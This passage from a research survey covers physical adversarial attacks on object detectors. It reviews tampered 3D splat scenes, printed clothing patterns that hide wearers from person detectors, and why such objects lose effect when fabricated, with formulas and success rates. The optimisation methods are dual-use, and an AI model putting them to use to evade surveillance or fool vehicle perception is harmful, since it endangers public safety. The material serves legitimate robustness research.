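DAGGER, the other attack, edits the finished Gaussians directly. It requires the scene file and white-box access to the detector, but not the original pictures. At each step it renders the scene, computes the detector's loss, and changes the colour coefficients to increase that loss, keeping them within a fixed distance of their original values. In one example it took 11 steps to make Faster R-CNN label a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. The evidence is a few such examples, with no success rate.

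Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, drop both requirements. Their attacker has only a downloaded scene file and knows nothing about the detector. The attacker renders the scene from about 25 angles in the target region and has an image-editing model change the object, for example by giving a car the appearance of grass. Fine-tuning then minimises

α · (mismatch with the edited pictures) + β · (mismatch with the original scene in all other views)

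so that the new appearance stays within the chosen region. The whole process takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

The experiments tested six detectors on a car seen from above and a stop sign seen from the ground. An attack succeeded if, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, a detector that had found the object in the original scene missed it or gave it another label.

| Edit | Success rate, all detectors | Lowest and highest for one detector |
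|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 65% of 509 views | 43% to 98% |
| Car as road | 51% of 509 views | 11% to 100% |
| Stop sign as clock | 59% of 707 views | 48% to 84% |
| Stop sign as football | 40% of 707 views | 20% to 52% |

Counting only views where the detector had found the original object is a better test than CLOAK's. It also shows how weak some detectors were from overhead. YOLOv8's 100% for the road texture comes from only the 50 views where it had found the original car, compared with 126 for YOLOv3.

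With these edits, a person who looked at the altered car from above would see grass too, so the detector is not making an error as it does with the turtle or a vehicle pattern. The file is deceptive because it looks normal from most angles and so may pass a quick inspection.

Hull and colleagues credit view-dependent colour with hiding the edit, but their experiments support this only indirectly. When they reduced the colour coefficients from nine per channel to one, which removes all dependence on direction, the attack remained about as strong within the target region. For YOLOv8, average precision stayed at 0.02 to 0.03, against 0.31 for the original car. That comparison does not measure how well the edit stayed hidden from other angles. In a separate test, they kept the view-dependent colours but set β to zero, and the new appearance spread into neighbouring views, so the term that protects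 those views is clearly necessary. The test does not show how much of the concealment needs view-dependent colour, since a car's roof is hard to see from the ground anyway.

Hull and colleagues also tested two published methods for protecting splatted scenes, rebuilding both because neither came with code. On average, these recovered 6.1% and 2.5% of the detections that the attack had removed. They limit their claims to digital scenes and leave printed objects for future work. Printing most of these edits would run into the problem *R-PGA* addresses, because the same spot on a printed surface cannot show grass from above and car paint from the side.

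## How can a clothing pattern survive folds and body motion?

A clothing pattern works best on a moving body when its designer has simulated folds and movement during the optimisation. In one test with worn garments, a pattern optimised on a stiff 3D figure hid people from a detector in 19% of video frames, while one optimised on a figure with warped and bent clothes did so in 86%. Later methods sample body poses or simulate the cloth. Walking remains difficult, and the most thorough of these methods kept a walking person undetected from start to finish in only 40% of three-second clips.

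### What cloth adds to the rigid case

Six numbers describe a car's pose, but SMPL, a standard 3D model of the human body, uses 72 for a person's. Clothes add more variation because they hang differently in each pose. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando et al., 2023) lists the jointed, moving body among the main difficulties in wearing such a pattern past a camera.

Folds distort neighbouring strips of cloth in different ways. Suppose a shirt hangs in vertical folds whose sides slope 60 degrees to the left and right. From straight ahead, every side appears at half its true width. If the camera moves 30 degrees to the right, the right-facing sides appear at 87% of their width and the left-facing sides vanish, an effect that no rotation of a rigid object would have.

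Fabric also stretches, and a swinging arm covers a different part of the chest in each frame. A tailor sews a shirt from flat panels, so two points that touch on the finished shirt may lie far apart on the printed sheet.

In principle, EOT can handle folds and body motion by averaging over random cloth shapes as well as random cameras. The designer then needs a way to generate thousands of realistic cloth shapes without too much computation.

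### Early answers

In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Kaidi Xu and colleagues put a patch on the front of a shirt and treated the cloth as a flat sheet. They modelled wrinkles with a thin plate spline, a smooth 2D warp that moves a few control points to chosen positions and bends the rest of the sheet as little as possible. The 3D logos described earlier are from the same year, and Arman Maesumi and colleagues (2021) also optimised patterns on 3D body models.

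AdvTexture (2022) repeats a pattern across the whole garment, so that some of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. The method doesn't use 3D modelling. The pattern is conspicuous, and because it has to repeat, it is hard to make it look like normal clothing.

### A camouflage pattern with movable parts

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), several of whom had designed AdvTexture a year earlier, returned to 3D modelling in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*. They dressed a virtual person in a T-shirt and trousers, rendered the figure with PyTorch3D and pasted it onto photographs. Their method, AdvCaT, lowers the detector's confidence in the box that best overlaps the person. The pattern has to resemble digital camouflage, with irregular patches in a few colours.

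To describe the patches, they scattered control points over the texture and gave each point a colour. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, every pixel takes the colour of the nearest control point. That rule gives no useful gradient, for the same reason that a triangle's edge gives none in an ordinary renderer. AdvCaT therefore gives each pixel x a probability for each colour i:

wᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖x − bᵢⱼ‖ / α), pᵢ = wᵢ / Σₖ wₖ

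Here bᵢⱼ is the position of the j-th control point with colour i, and α sets how gradual the boundaries are. Suppose a pixel is 2 units from the only green point and 3 units from the only brown point, with α = 1. The pixel is green with probability 0.73. If the green point moves 0.1 closer, the probability rises to 0.75, whereas under the ordinary rule nothing would change.

Fabric needs one definite colour at each point, not a probability. Drawing a colour at random would again break the gradient, so AdvCaT uses the Gumbel-softmax trick. It adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each probability. Picking the colour with the highest total is equivalent to drawing from the probabilities. During optimisation, a soft version replaces the pick:

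colour = Σᵢ cᵢ · softmax((gᵢ + log pᵢ) / τ)

With random numbers of 0.2 for green and 0.6 for brown, the totals in the example are −0.11 and −0.71, so green has the higher total. At the temperature used in training, τ = 0.3, the pixel becomes a blend of 88% green and 12% brown, which has a gradient. For testing and printing, the program uses pure green.

Hu and colleagues also let the optimiser adjust the "random" numbers within limits, which gives it some control over individual pixels. More control made the attack stronger but the camouflage less convincing. When 93 people rated naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, the final shirt averaged 4.89. Two ordinary patterns scored 5.05 and 6.08, and five earlier adversarial designs scored significantly lower than AdvCaT.

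### Warping cloth across its seams

The texture map for a printable garment is its sewing pattern, with every panel flat and to scale. Warping this map imitates moving cloth poorly because panels that are sewn together in the garment can be separated on the map. Suppose the front panel fills columns 0 to 99, the back panel fills columns 200 to 299, and a seam joins column 99 to column 200. If the cloth shifts by three columns, the place on the body that showed column 98 should now show column 201. Warping the map instead gives column 101, which lies in the empty space between the panels, so background colour appears on the rendered shirt.

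Hu and colleagues solved this with a second map, on which points that touch on the garment also touch. A program makes this map from the sewing pattern by gradually pulling matching edges together while limiting how much the triangles deform. The map distorts distances, so it can't be used for printing.

For each pixel, the renderer finds the visible point on the sewing pattern and the same point on the second map. It shifts that second point with a random thin plate spline, then maps the shifted point back to the sewing pattern and reads the colour there. A separate step bends the mesh with a 3D version of the spline. Neither step is a physical simulation, since the cloth has no weight and the virtual person does not walk.

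In rendered tests, AdvCaT evaded Faster R-CNN in 99.36% of images, averaged over 37 viewing angles, compared with 0.85% for random camouflage. An image counted as a success if the detector produced no box with a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the person. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, AdvTexture would have done just as well. When the researchers deformed the clothes more strongly than in training, a pattern optimised without warping or bending failed much more often. Warping on the second map gave most of the protection, and adding mesh bending helped only slightly.

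The researchers then had three sets of clothes printed and sewn. Three actors wore each set and turned slowly in a circle 3 metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which produced 192 frames per set.

| Pattern | Frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer |
|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 0% |
| AdvCaT without warping or bending | 19.27% |
| AdvCaT with both | 85.94% |

This is strong evidence that the two deformation steps matter in the physical world, because the two adversarial sets came from the same method and the random one had no effect. The conditions were mild, though, as the actors were all 175 to 178 cm tall and only turned on the spot. The success rate stayed above 61.5% at distances of less than 4 metres.

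### Sampling poses the wearer has not yet taken

AdvCaT's virtual person held one pose. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) measured the effect of movement, using a neural radiance field that can take any pose and is built from a short video of the wearer.

An ordinary radiance field stores its colours inside a network, which makes a garment slow to edit. UV-Attack uses a version that instead returns a body part and a texture coordinate for each pixel, which the program uses to look up the colour in a separate texture. As with the turtle, each pixel depends on the texture in a simple way once the pose is fixed, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the radiance field. This avoids the memory problem that prevented ViewFool from using gradients. Li and colleagues also removed the viewing direction from the colour calculation, so the colours can't change with the viewpoint, as they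 could in PGA, where this made them unprintable.

The new poses are random samples from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to poses from the wearer's video and a public image collection. The pattern was made by optimising the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The next table gives success rates on 1,000 new poses, where a box counts as a detection only if its IoU is above 0.1. Each pattern was tested on the detector it was designed against.

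| Pattern and training poses | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT, one pose | 25.5% | 23.4% |
| Image generator, one pose | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| UV-Attack, poses from a video | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| UV-Attack, sampled poses | 85.8% | 88.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came from varying the pose, mostly by using the frames of a video. Inventing further poses added 3 to 6 points. When the person held still, AdvCaT's pattern did nearly as well as UV-Attack's against Faster R-CNN (97.2% versus 98.4%), but in motion its score fell by 70 points. Li and colleagues had to rebuild AdvCaT inside their own body model, so its exact score in motion may not be fair to the original, but the drop is too large for the rebuild alone to explain.

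Covering more of the body also helps a pattern evade detection. A pattern on the upper body alone evaded Faster R-CNN in 23% of images. Adding the arms raised this to 47%, and adding the thighs as well raised it to 84%.

For the physical test, Li and colleagues printed long-sleeved tops and trousers. The success rate against Faster R-CNN was 80% to 84% in three one-minute videos, filmed in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library, and 92% to 98% in six other scenes with 100 frames each. The success rate seems to depend on the wearer, since in simulation it fell by 20% to 35% when someone wore a pattern optimised for another person. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in body shape and habits of movement. Their model imitates folds by warping the texture with a thin plate spline, much like the method used for the 2020 T-shirt, and does not include loose cloth.

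### Simulating the cloth

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated the cloth directly. They animated a walking figure and used HOOD, a neural network trained to predict how garments move, to drape a T-shirt and trousers over it in each frame. For each walk, they chose the fabric's weight and stiffness at random, from light and soft to heavy and stiff. They pinned the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body to keep the clothes from drifting. They also gave the figure a hat, which they modelled as a rigid dome.

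The pattern starts from photographs of real garments. Before the optimisation begins, a program reduces each photograph to six colours and converts them to printing inks and back, so the optimiser can use only colours that the printer can produce. The method then uses AdvCaT's control points and soft colour choice.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the loss, because a pattern can work on average and still fail at the same moment of every stride. If Lₜ is the detector's confidence in frame t, they minimise

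L = Σₜ wₜ · Lₜ, with wₜ = exp(γLₜ) / Σₖ exp(γLₖ)

where γ = 2. In a walk of 16 frames with a confidence of 0.9 in one frame and 0.1 in the others, the bad frame gets 25% of the weight instead of 6%. The emphasis fades in longer sequences. Among 100 frames, the same bad frame would get only 5%.

The program computes these weights from the current losses and treats them as constants when it differentiates, so each step follows the exact gradient of the log-sum-exp function. The hard-view sampling in *R-PGA* only approximates this gradient.

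### Scoring a whole walk

An average over frames can hide what matters to a security camera, which may need to detect a person only once. Zhou and colleagues therefore report three figures:

- The sequence success rate is the share of frames in each video without a valid detection, averaged over videos. A detection needs a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1.
- The tail confidence (conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR) is the detector's average confidence in the worst tenth of each video's frames, from the attacker's point of view. Lower is better for the attacker.
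- The non-detection rate is the share of videos in which even the highest confidence and the highest IoU stay below those thresholds.

Against YOLOv3 in simulation, their clothes reached 94.7%, 22.0% and 73.6% on the three measures. In recordings of people wearing the printed clothes, the figures were 86.2%, 51.6% and 39.6%. The frame average therefore fell by less than 9 percentage points, but the share of videos with no detections fell by nearly half. The detections must have been concentrated in some of the clips, because if each of the 180 frames in a clip had carried an independent 14% chance of detection, almost every clip would have contained at least one.

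They also made versions of the outfit without the hat's pattern, without the frame weighting and without the cloth simulation.

| Version | Frames, simulated | Frames, worn | Whole videos, worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| No frame weighting | 86.1% | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Removing the cloth simulation reduced the outfit's effectiveness the most. Frame weighting improved the average moderately and the whole-video results greatly, as its designers intended. The last column is based on a small number of clips. The paper's main text mentions 200 physical clips, but its supplement describes 48 for each version, and the percentages fit 48. If 48 is correct, the full outfit escaped detection in 19 clips, the version without frame weighting in two, and the version without cloth simulation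 in one.

The comparison with earlier patterns is less convincing. In simulation, AdvTexture had a sequence success rate of 80.7% and AdvCaT had 40.8%. But all the cameras looked down at angles of 40 to 70 degrees. Zhou and colleagues trained their outfit for this range, while AdvCaT was not trained for it and had been tested with a camera 1.55 metres above the ground. Without its hat, the new outfit scored lower than AdvTexture. Steep angles also seem to make people hard to detect whatever they wear. The weakest attack in the comparison succeeded in 7% of frames at 40 degrees and 53% at 70 degrees, but the published tables don't include ordinary clothes, so readers can't tell how much of that is due to the camera angle.

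The choice of fabric made little difference to any finished pattern in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. AdvTexture scored 80% on denim, 80% on cotton and 84% on chiffon, AdvCaT scored 39% to 40% on all three, and their new method scored 90% to 92%. These results don't support their conclusion that earlier patterns suffer when the fabric changes. Cloth movement did clearly matter during optimisation.

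### Standing, walking and swinging the arms

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) measures most directly how a wearer's movement affects clothes. Its patterns are designed for cameras mounted high above a road. The virtual person moves by skinning, a standard animation method in which each point of the mesh follows a weighted average of the movements of nearby bones. The clothes bend with the limbs but do not swing or form new wrinkles.

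Their loss also works on sequences, in runs of eight frames, but each frame's weight grows with the number of consecutive frames just before it in which the detector missed the person, so a detection that interrupts a long run of misses is penalized more. With the simplest settings, a single detection in a run of five frames adds 0.09 to the loss if it comes in the first frame and 0.33 if it comes in the last, whereas a plain average would add 0.20 in either case. The aim is a long unbroken gap in detection, because tracking software can usually bridge a short one.

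In simulation these additions helped only a little. Against YOLOv5, the success rate was 82.8% without them, 84.3% with body motion, 85.4% with the sequence loss, and 89.9% with both plus a method for hiding the joins where the pattern repeats. For the physical test, the researchers filmed ten videos, half of them indoors, of people performing six movements. The table shows how often YOLOv5 detected the people, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. AdvReal is an earlier pattern from members of the same group.

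| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvTexture | 8% | 22% | 61% | 53% | 49% | 17% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 23% | 52% | 57% | 42% | 12% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 18% | 29% | 36% | 16% | 8% |

AdvTexture, which was designed without a 3D model, worked as well as AdvSerial on a person standing still. When the person walked, the detector found the AdvTexture wearer in about half the frames and the AdvSerial wearer in about a third. Tests in which actors stand or turn slowly, as in the AdvCaT study, will therefore overstate how well a pattern works on someone walking past. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the effect of movement, because Huang and colleagues designed their pattern against YOLOv5 and generally took the rival patterns ready-made from their designers.

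They attribute the failures during walking and arm swings to the body blocking parts of the pattern and to visible limbs that form a human outline. That is plausible for arm swings, but it doesn't explain why the pattern hid the wearer much better during running than during walking, since running moves the limbs at least as much. They also report that AdvSerial is less effective when the camera looks almost straight down, because the head and shoulders then cover the pattern on the torso.

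### Small tiles and thermal cameras

Some recent designs try to make the pattern tolerate folds. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from 76 small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. Each tile carries its own part of the attack, so a fold that spoils one should leave others intact. The optimiser chooses tiles with a variant of the Gumbel-softmax trick. It renders only the selected tile at each place, rather than a blend, and uses the soft probabilities only to compute the gradient. It therefore trains on pictures of a garment that someone could print, although the gradient is only approximate.

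The virtual wearer is a set of Gaussian splats whose positions never change, so the optimisation includes no folds or movement. In simulation, AdvTiles evaded YOLOv5 in 97.5% of images, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. However, two older patterns did equally well when Wang and colleagues repeated them over the whole outfit, so the main advantage of tiles is that they evade detection this well while looking natural. In a separate test of distance, the success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. The manufactured clothes evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues report these results by angle but not by movement, so it remains unclear whether the tiles tolerate folds better than a continuous pattern.

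Researchers have also used cloth models to design clothing that fools thermal cameras, which record heat instead of colour. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothes with patches of insulating material, which look dark to the camera because they stay cooler than the surrounding cloth. The optimiser moves and rotates the patches on a 3D clothing mesh. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) addresses systems that combine visible-light and thermal cameras. Its method renders the same clothing mesh in both visible light and thermal infrared.

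## How much is lost between the rendered and the fabricated object, and why?

Most adversarial objects lose some of their effect when someone makes and photographs them. Reported losses range from almost none to about three-quarters, and a few patterns worked better on a model car than in simulation. The physics behind the losses is well understood, but researchers have rarely measured how much each cause contributes.

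The table compares rendered and fabricated results from studies that report both. A higher figure means a stronger attack in every row. The last four rows give the share of the plain car's detection score that the pattern removed. That score is AP@0.5, except for FCA, where it is the share of images in which the detector correctly found the car. One row comes from *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a car pattern designed against several detectors at once.

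| Object | What counts as success | Rendered | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Target label | 83% (average of 200 objects) | 82% |
| Baseball | Target label | 83% (same average) | 59% |
| TT3D's reconstructed objects | Target label | 89% (ResNet-101) | 76% to 92% |
| Traffic cone for camera and LiDAR | Both models miss it | 100% | 90% (miniature) |
| AdvCaT clothing | Detector misses the wearer | 99% | 86% |
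| Clothing designed with simulated cloth | Frame without a detection | 95% | 86% |
| Liu and colleagues' pattern, 1:18 car | Confidence below 50% | 77% to 82% | 66% to 73% |
| FCA, toy car | Share of detections removed | 65% | 35% |
| ACTIVE, 1:10 car | Share of AP removed | 79% | 90% |
| RAUCA, 1:12 car | Share of AP removed | 57% | 74% |
| *R-PGA*, 1:24 car | Share of AP removed | 96% | 69% |

The test conditions differ between the two columns, so fabrication doesn't account for the whole difference. RAUCA's designers attribute its better result on the model car to easier camera angles, which may also explain ACTIVE's better result. The baseball's rendered figure is an average over 200 objects that varied widely in adversarial strength, so the baseball's own texture may have been weak before printing. To isolate the effect of fabrication, researchers would have to render the object from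 the same position and in the same light as each photograph, then compare the pairs. None of these studies appears to have done so.

### Losses before printing

Some of the loss appears as soon as a pattern or shape is moved to a different renderer. Suryanto and colleagues found this with FCA's pattern in Unreal Engine, and the *MeshAdv* shapes lost nearly all their targeted effect in Mitsuba.

Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), who present UNDREAM in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, attribute such failures to the order in which researchers usually work. Researchers often optimise a flat pattern by pasting it into pictures of a scene, and only afterwards put it on an object inside the simulator. The simulator's lights and materials then change the pattern's appearance, which weakens the attack.

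Many methods try to prepare for this by randomly altering the rendered picture during optimisation. Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* that such alterations don't fully account for the object's shape or the way light falls on it. For example, brightening the whole picture doesn't reproduce the effect of moving a lamp, which might brighten a car's bonnet and darken its door. Their method varies the 3D scene instead.

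### Printed colours

A printer cannot produce some colours and produces others inaccurately. As a hypothetical example, suppose the renderer assumes that black reflects 0% of the light and white 100%, but printed black reflects 5% and printed white 85%. If the printer compresses all shades evenly into this narrower range, the difference in brightness between any two patches shrinks by a fifth.

Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even with advanced commercial 3D printing. They placed a 3D-printed model beside its digital texture and a laser-printed copy of that texture, and the colours clearly differed. The errors varied from one 3D print to the next, so no single correction would have removed them. Because they sampled wide colour ranges for the turtle, its pattern stayed adversarial despite these errors. They expected a more accurate printer, or a more precise model of its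 colours, to allow subtler changes to the texture.

Some methods add a non-printability score to the loss, as Li, Tan and colleagues do for vehicle patterns. The score typically sums the distance from each colour in the texture to the nearest colour in a list of printable ones. This steers the optimiser away from unprintable colours, but it can't correct for a printer that makes every red too dark.

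The lamp can also change how colours look. Most renderers describe light with three numbers, for red, green and blue, but an ink reflects each wavelength differently, so two inks that match in daylight may look different under an LED lamp.

### Highlights

A glossy surface reflects some light before it reaches the pigment, so the reflection has the colour of the lamp and not of the paint. The brightness of a patch is then

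I = E · t + h

where E is the light reaching the surface, t is the albedo and h is the highlight. Suppose that E = 1 and that a dark patch with t = 0.2 lies beside a light one with t = 0.6. Their brightnesses are 0.2 and 0.6, a ratio of 3 to 1. A highlight of 0.3 raises them to 0.5 and 0.9, a ratio of only 1.8 to 1.

The light from the two patches still differs by 0.4, but cameras store brightness on a curve that compresses bright tones, roughly I^(1/2.2). On this curve the patches become 0.48 and 0.79 without the highlight, and 0.73 and 0.95 with it, so the difference that reaches the detector shrinks from 0.31 to 0.22. If the highlight is 0.8, both patches reach the camera's maximum of 1 and the pattern disappears.

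The 0.3 highlight also makes colours paler. It changes a red patch with colour values of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.4, 0.4), which is pink. The highlight moves when the camera does, so a different part of the pattern fades in each view.

Random brightness changes imitate a highlight poorly. Multiplying all the pixels by the same number doesn't change the 3 to 1 ratio. Adding a constant reduces the ratio, but across the whole picture, whereas a highlight covers only one moving spot.

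A maker can avoid most of the mismatch between real and rendered reflections by choosing a matt surface, which reflects light more like the renderer's simple model. Liu, Wang and colleagues, for example, printed their pattern on matt plastic film.

### Shadows and bounced light

A shadow can reverse the contrast between two patches of paint. Suppose direct sun supplies 80% of the light on a car door and the sky supplies the rest. If a pole's shadow falls on the light patch from the last example, the patch's brightness drops from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The dark patch beside it, still in the sun, stays at 0.2 and now looks brighter. The shadow's edge also adds a boundary that was not in the renders used for optimisation.

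Light from nearby surfaces has a gentler effect. On open ground, a vertical car door faces half ground and half sky, so ground that receives light E and has albedo ρ sends ρE/2 to the door. That is 5% of E for asphalt with an albedo of 0.1, and 40% for snow with an albedo of 0.8. Grass also tints the light green. The reflected light on a toy car on a white tabletop is closer to that on a car in snow than on a road.

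With fixed surroundings, this light only scales the colours of the door, so it doesn't make the picture harder to differentiate. The error comes from leaving it out or simulating the wrong ground. But light that bounces between two painted surfaces makes the picture depend nonlinearly on the texture, as described for the turtle. No published test appears to vary only the shadows or only the bounced light and measure the effect on a fabricated object.

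### Shape, finish and fit

Printing errors matter most for an attack that relies on shading. The same displacement tilts a small facet more than a large one. If a printer is accurate to 0.2 mm, a facet 2 mm high could tilt by nearly 6 degrees, enough to mask a deliberate dent of the same angle, while a facet 50 mm high would tilt by only 0.2 degrees. Broad dents should therefore survive printing better than fine ones.

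Surface finish could have a similar effect. Many 3D printers build an object in layers, which leave small ridges on sloping surfaces. Sanding the ridges changes the shape slightly, and a clear coating adds gloss.

There is little evidence on how much is lost or why. Physical tests of adversarial shapes have mostly used laser scanners, whose distance errors of a centimetre or so are much larger than a typical 3D printer's dimensional errors. No one appears to have published measurements of how a 3D print's accuracy or finish changes its effect on a camera-based model.

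Vehicle patterns usually come as flat sheets, which can't cover a panel that curves in two directions without stretching or wrinkling. If a flat disc of film with a 25 cm radius is pressed onto a dome with a 50 cm radius of curvature, the disc's rim is about 4% too long for the circle it has to cover. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attributes weak physical results partly to unrealistic training images and partly to poor methods of applying patterns. It proposes PAV-Camou, which adjusts the mapping between the flat texture and the 3D model to reduce distortion.

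### Scale

All the vehicle results in the table come from toys and scale models. A 1:24 model photographed from 50 cm looks geometrically like a full-size car photographed from 12 metres, and matt and gloss paint reflect light at the same angles on both. But the lamps and lenses are not scaled down with the car.

The sun lights both ends of a real car equally. If a small lamp is 1 metre from the near end of a 20 cm model car and 1.2 metres from the far end, the far end gets 31% less light, because light falls off with the square of the distance.

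Close-up photographs are also harder to keep in focus. A camera focused at distance d₁ spreads a point at distance d₂ into a disc on its sensor with a width of about

A · f · (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

where f is the focal length and A is the width of the lens opening. Dividing both distances by 24 makes the blur 24 times as wide. Take a phone with f = 5 mm, A = 2.8 mm and sensor pixels 0.0014 mm wide. When it focuses on the front of the model at 20 cm, a point 30 cm away spreads over about 17 pixels. On a full-size car, with the distances scaled up to 4.8 and 7.2 metres, the blur is less than one pixel. Shrinking the photograph for the detector hides some of this difference.

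Blur removes fine detail first, so smooth patterns should survive it better. In a related simulation result, Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the penalty on differences between neighbouring texture points, and the success rate on the attacked detectors fell from 77% to 64%. Designers could also simulate the camera. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) describes a simulated camera that users can calibrate against a real one and combine with a differentiable renderer, though it is intended for robotics and reconstructing scenes from photographs.

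A tabletop test also doesn't capture the effect of haze, which over long distances dims the light from the car and adds grey light. This reduces contrast much as a highlight does. The renderer in *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025), used to design patterns that fool detectors on drones, simulates this scattering as well as surface reflection and indirect light.

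### Comparing the remedies

To account for colour errors in printing, designers can sample a wide range of possible errors, as Athalye and colleagues did, or measure their printer's errors and map them. According to Athalye and colleagues, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues (2016) used such a colour map when they made eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. A map works if the printer makes the same errors each time, while sampling also works if the errors vary.

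Correcting for the average printing error and sampling the remaining variation complement each other. Suppose a printer makes red too dark by 0.15 on average, and by between 0.10 and 0.20 on any given print. A designer who measures the average can correct for it and then sample errors of only ±0.05. Without that measurement, a designer who knows only that errors can reach 0.20 in either direction has to sample ±0.20, a range four times as wide. Wider ranges generally require larger changes to the texture.

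Neither method handles highlights or shadows, which depend on the shape of the object and the positions of the lights. Accounting for them requires a renderer that simulates them, with realistic values for the film's roughness, the ground and the sky. The optimiser must either be given these values or sample them too.

UNDREAM combines a realistic simulator, Unreal Engine, with a differentiable renderer, Mitsuba. It computes the vision model's error on an Unreal picture, then passes the pixel gradients to a matching Mitsuba scene, which converts them into gradients for the texture. The two programs need not agree exactly. If a pixel brightens by 0.3 per unit of albedo in Unreal and by 0.8 in Mitsuba, the gradient from that pixel is too large but has the right sign. When the mismatch varies across the picture, however, the sum over all pixels can point in the wrong direction. Phute and colleagues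 tested UNDREAM only in simulation, where its attacks lowered a detector's mean average precision from 100% to 6.9%.

Capturing the real object from photographs replaces guesses about its shape and materials with observations, but it doesn't correct printing errors. The film carrying the pattern also covers the photographed paint, so the film's finish matters more than the car's. *R-PGA* describes putting plain stickers on the object before photographing it, to mark where the pattern will go. If the final pattern is printed on the same material as the stickers, the capture should also record the right gloss, although the paper doesn't test this separately.

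### OPDR

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that recent renderers have largely solved the problem of physical robustness, and cite their own group's OPDR (Optical Imaging Physical Process Driven Differentiable Renderer) as an example. According to *R-PGA*, the original OPDR paper, *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Camouflage for Object Detection via Differentiable Rendering and Style Learning* (2026), combines a renderer that simulates indirect light with a network that makes the pattern look natural.

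OPDR simulates both direct light from a source and light reflected by the surroundings. Its BRDF depends on wavelength as well as direction.

OPDR softens edges and overlaps to obtain gradients, as the Soft Rasterizer does. It also blends the four nearest texture points at each pixel, but this may still leave gaps in distant views.

The evidence for OPDR is stronger in simulation than in photographs. When Liu, Wang and colleagues re-optimised older attacks with OPDR, success rates in CARLA rose. Their own pattern lost 9 to 11 percentage points when they moved it from CARLA to a 1:18 model car. They attribute the loss mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the ones they photographed.

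That is a modest loss, but they report no physical result for a pattern designed with another renderer, so it's unclear how much OPDR helped. The matt film also suppressed the highlights that OPDR can simulate and simpler renderers leave out, so a glossy car would have been a harder test.

### Six patterns on one toy car

*R-PGA* compares six patterns on the same 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5. Lou and colleagues printed each pattern on stickers and took about 1,200 photographs per pattern, from all sides of the car. The camera was 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres for a real car, and 30 or 60 degrees above the horizontal. The table gives YOLOv3's AP@0.5, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

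| Pattern | Simulation | Toy car, average | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| *R-PGA* | 2.3% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 32.8% | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| RAUCA, end-to-end | 11.2% | 34.5% | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% |
| GCAC | 12.1% | 56.2% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% |
| GRAC | 15.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 45.0% | 81.6% |
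| DTA | 34.6% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% |

In these figures, the new method's best rival is ACTIVE, which it beats by 4.4 percentage points. *R-PGA* names the end-to-end RAUCA as the best rival and reports a lead of 6.1 points.

ACTIVE ranked fifth of the six in simulation but second on the toy car, where it beat both GCAC and GRAC by more than 20 points. The other five patterns kept their relative order. The strongest and weakest patterns were the same in both tests, but anyone using the simulated results to choose between ACTIVE and GCAC would have picked GCAC, the weaker of the two on the toy car. Another table in the paper lists the simulated YOLOv3 figures under different method names. GCAC and GRAC beat ACTIVE there too, so the reversal doesn't depend on which table is right.

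Lighting explains most of GCAC's loss of effectiveness. In normal light it did slightly better than ACTIVE, but in low light the detector found the GCAC car nearly as well as the plain one. Dim light and camera noise may have weakened the pattern's colours while leaving the car's outline visible. ACTIVE's random changes of brightness and contrast during optimisation may have protected it from this. GRAC did poorly in both strong and low light even though its design included the interaction between light and surface, which suggests that modelling light isn't enough by itself.

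Switching from the usual virtual Audi E-Tron to a Q5 may also have helped ACTIVE, whose repeating pattern is meant to fit any vehicle. But DTA also repeats its pattern and did worst, so ease of fitting cannot be the whole explanation.

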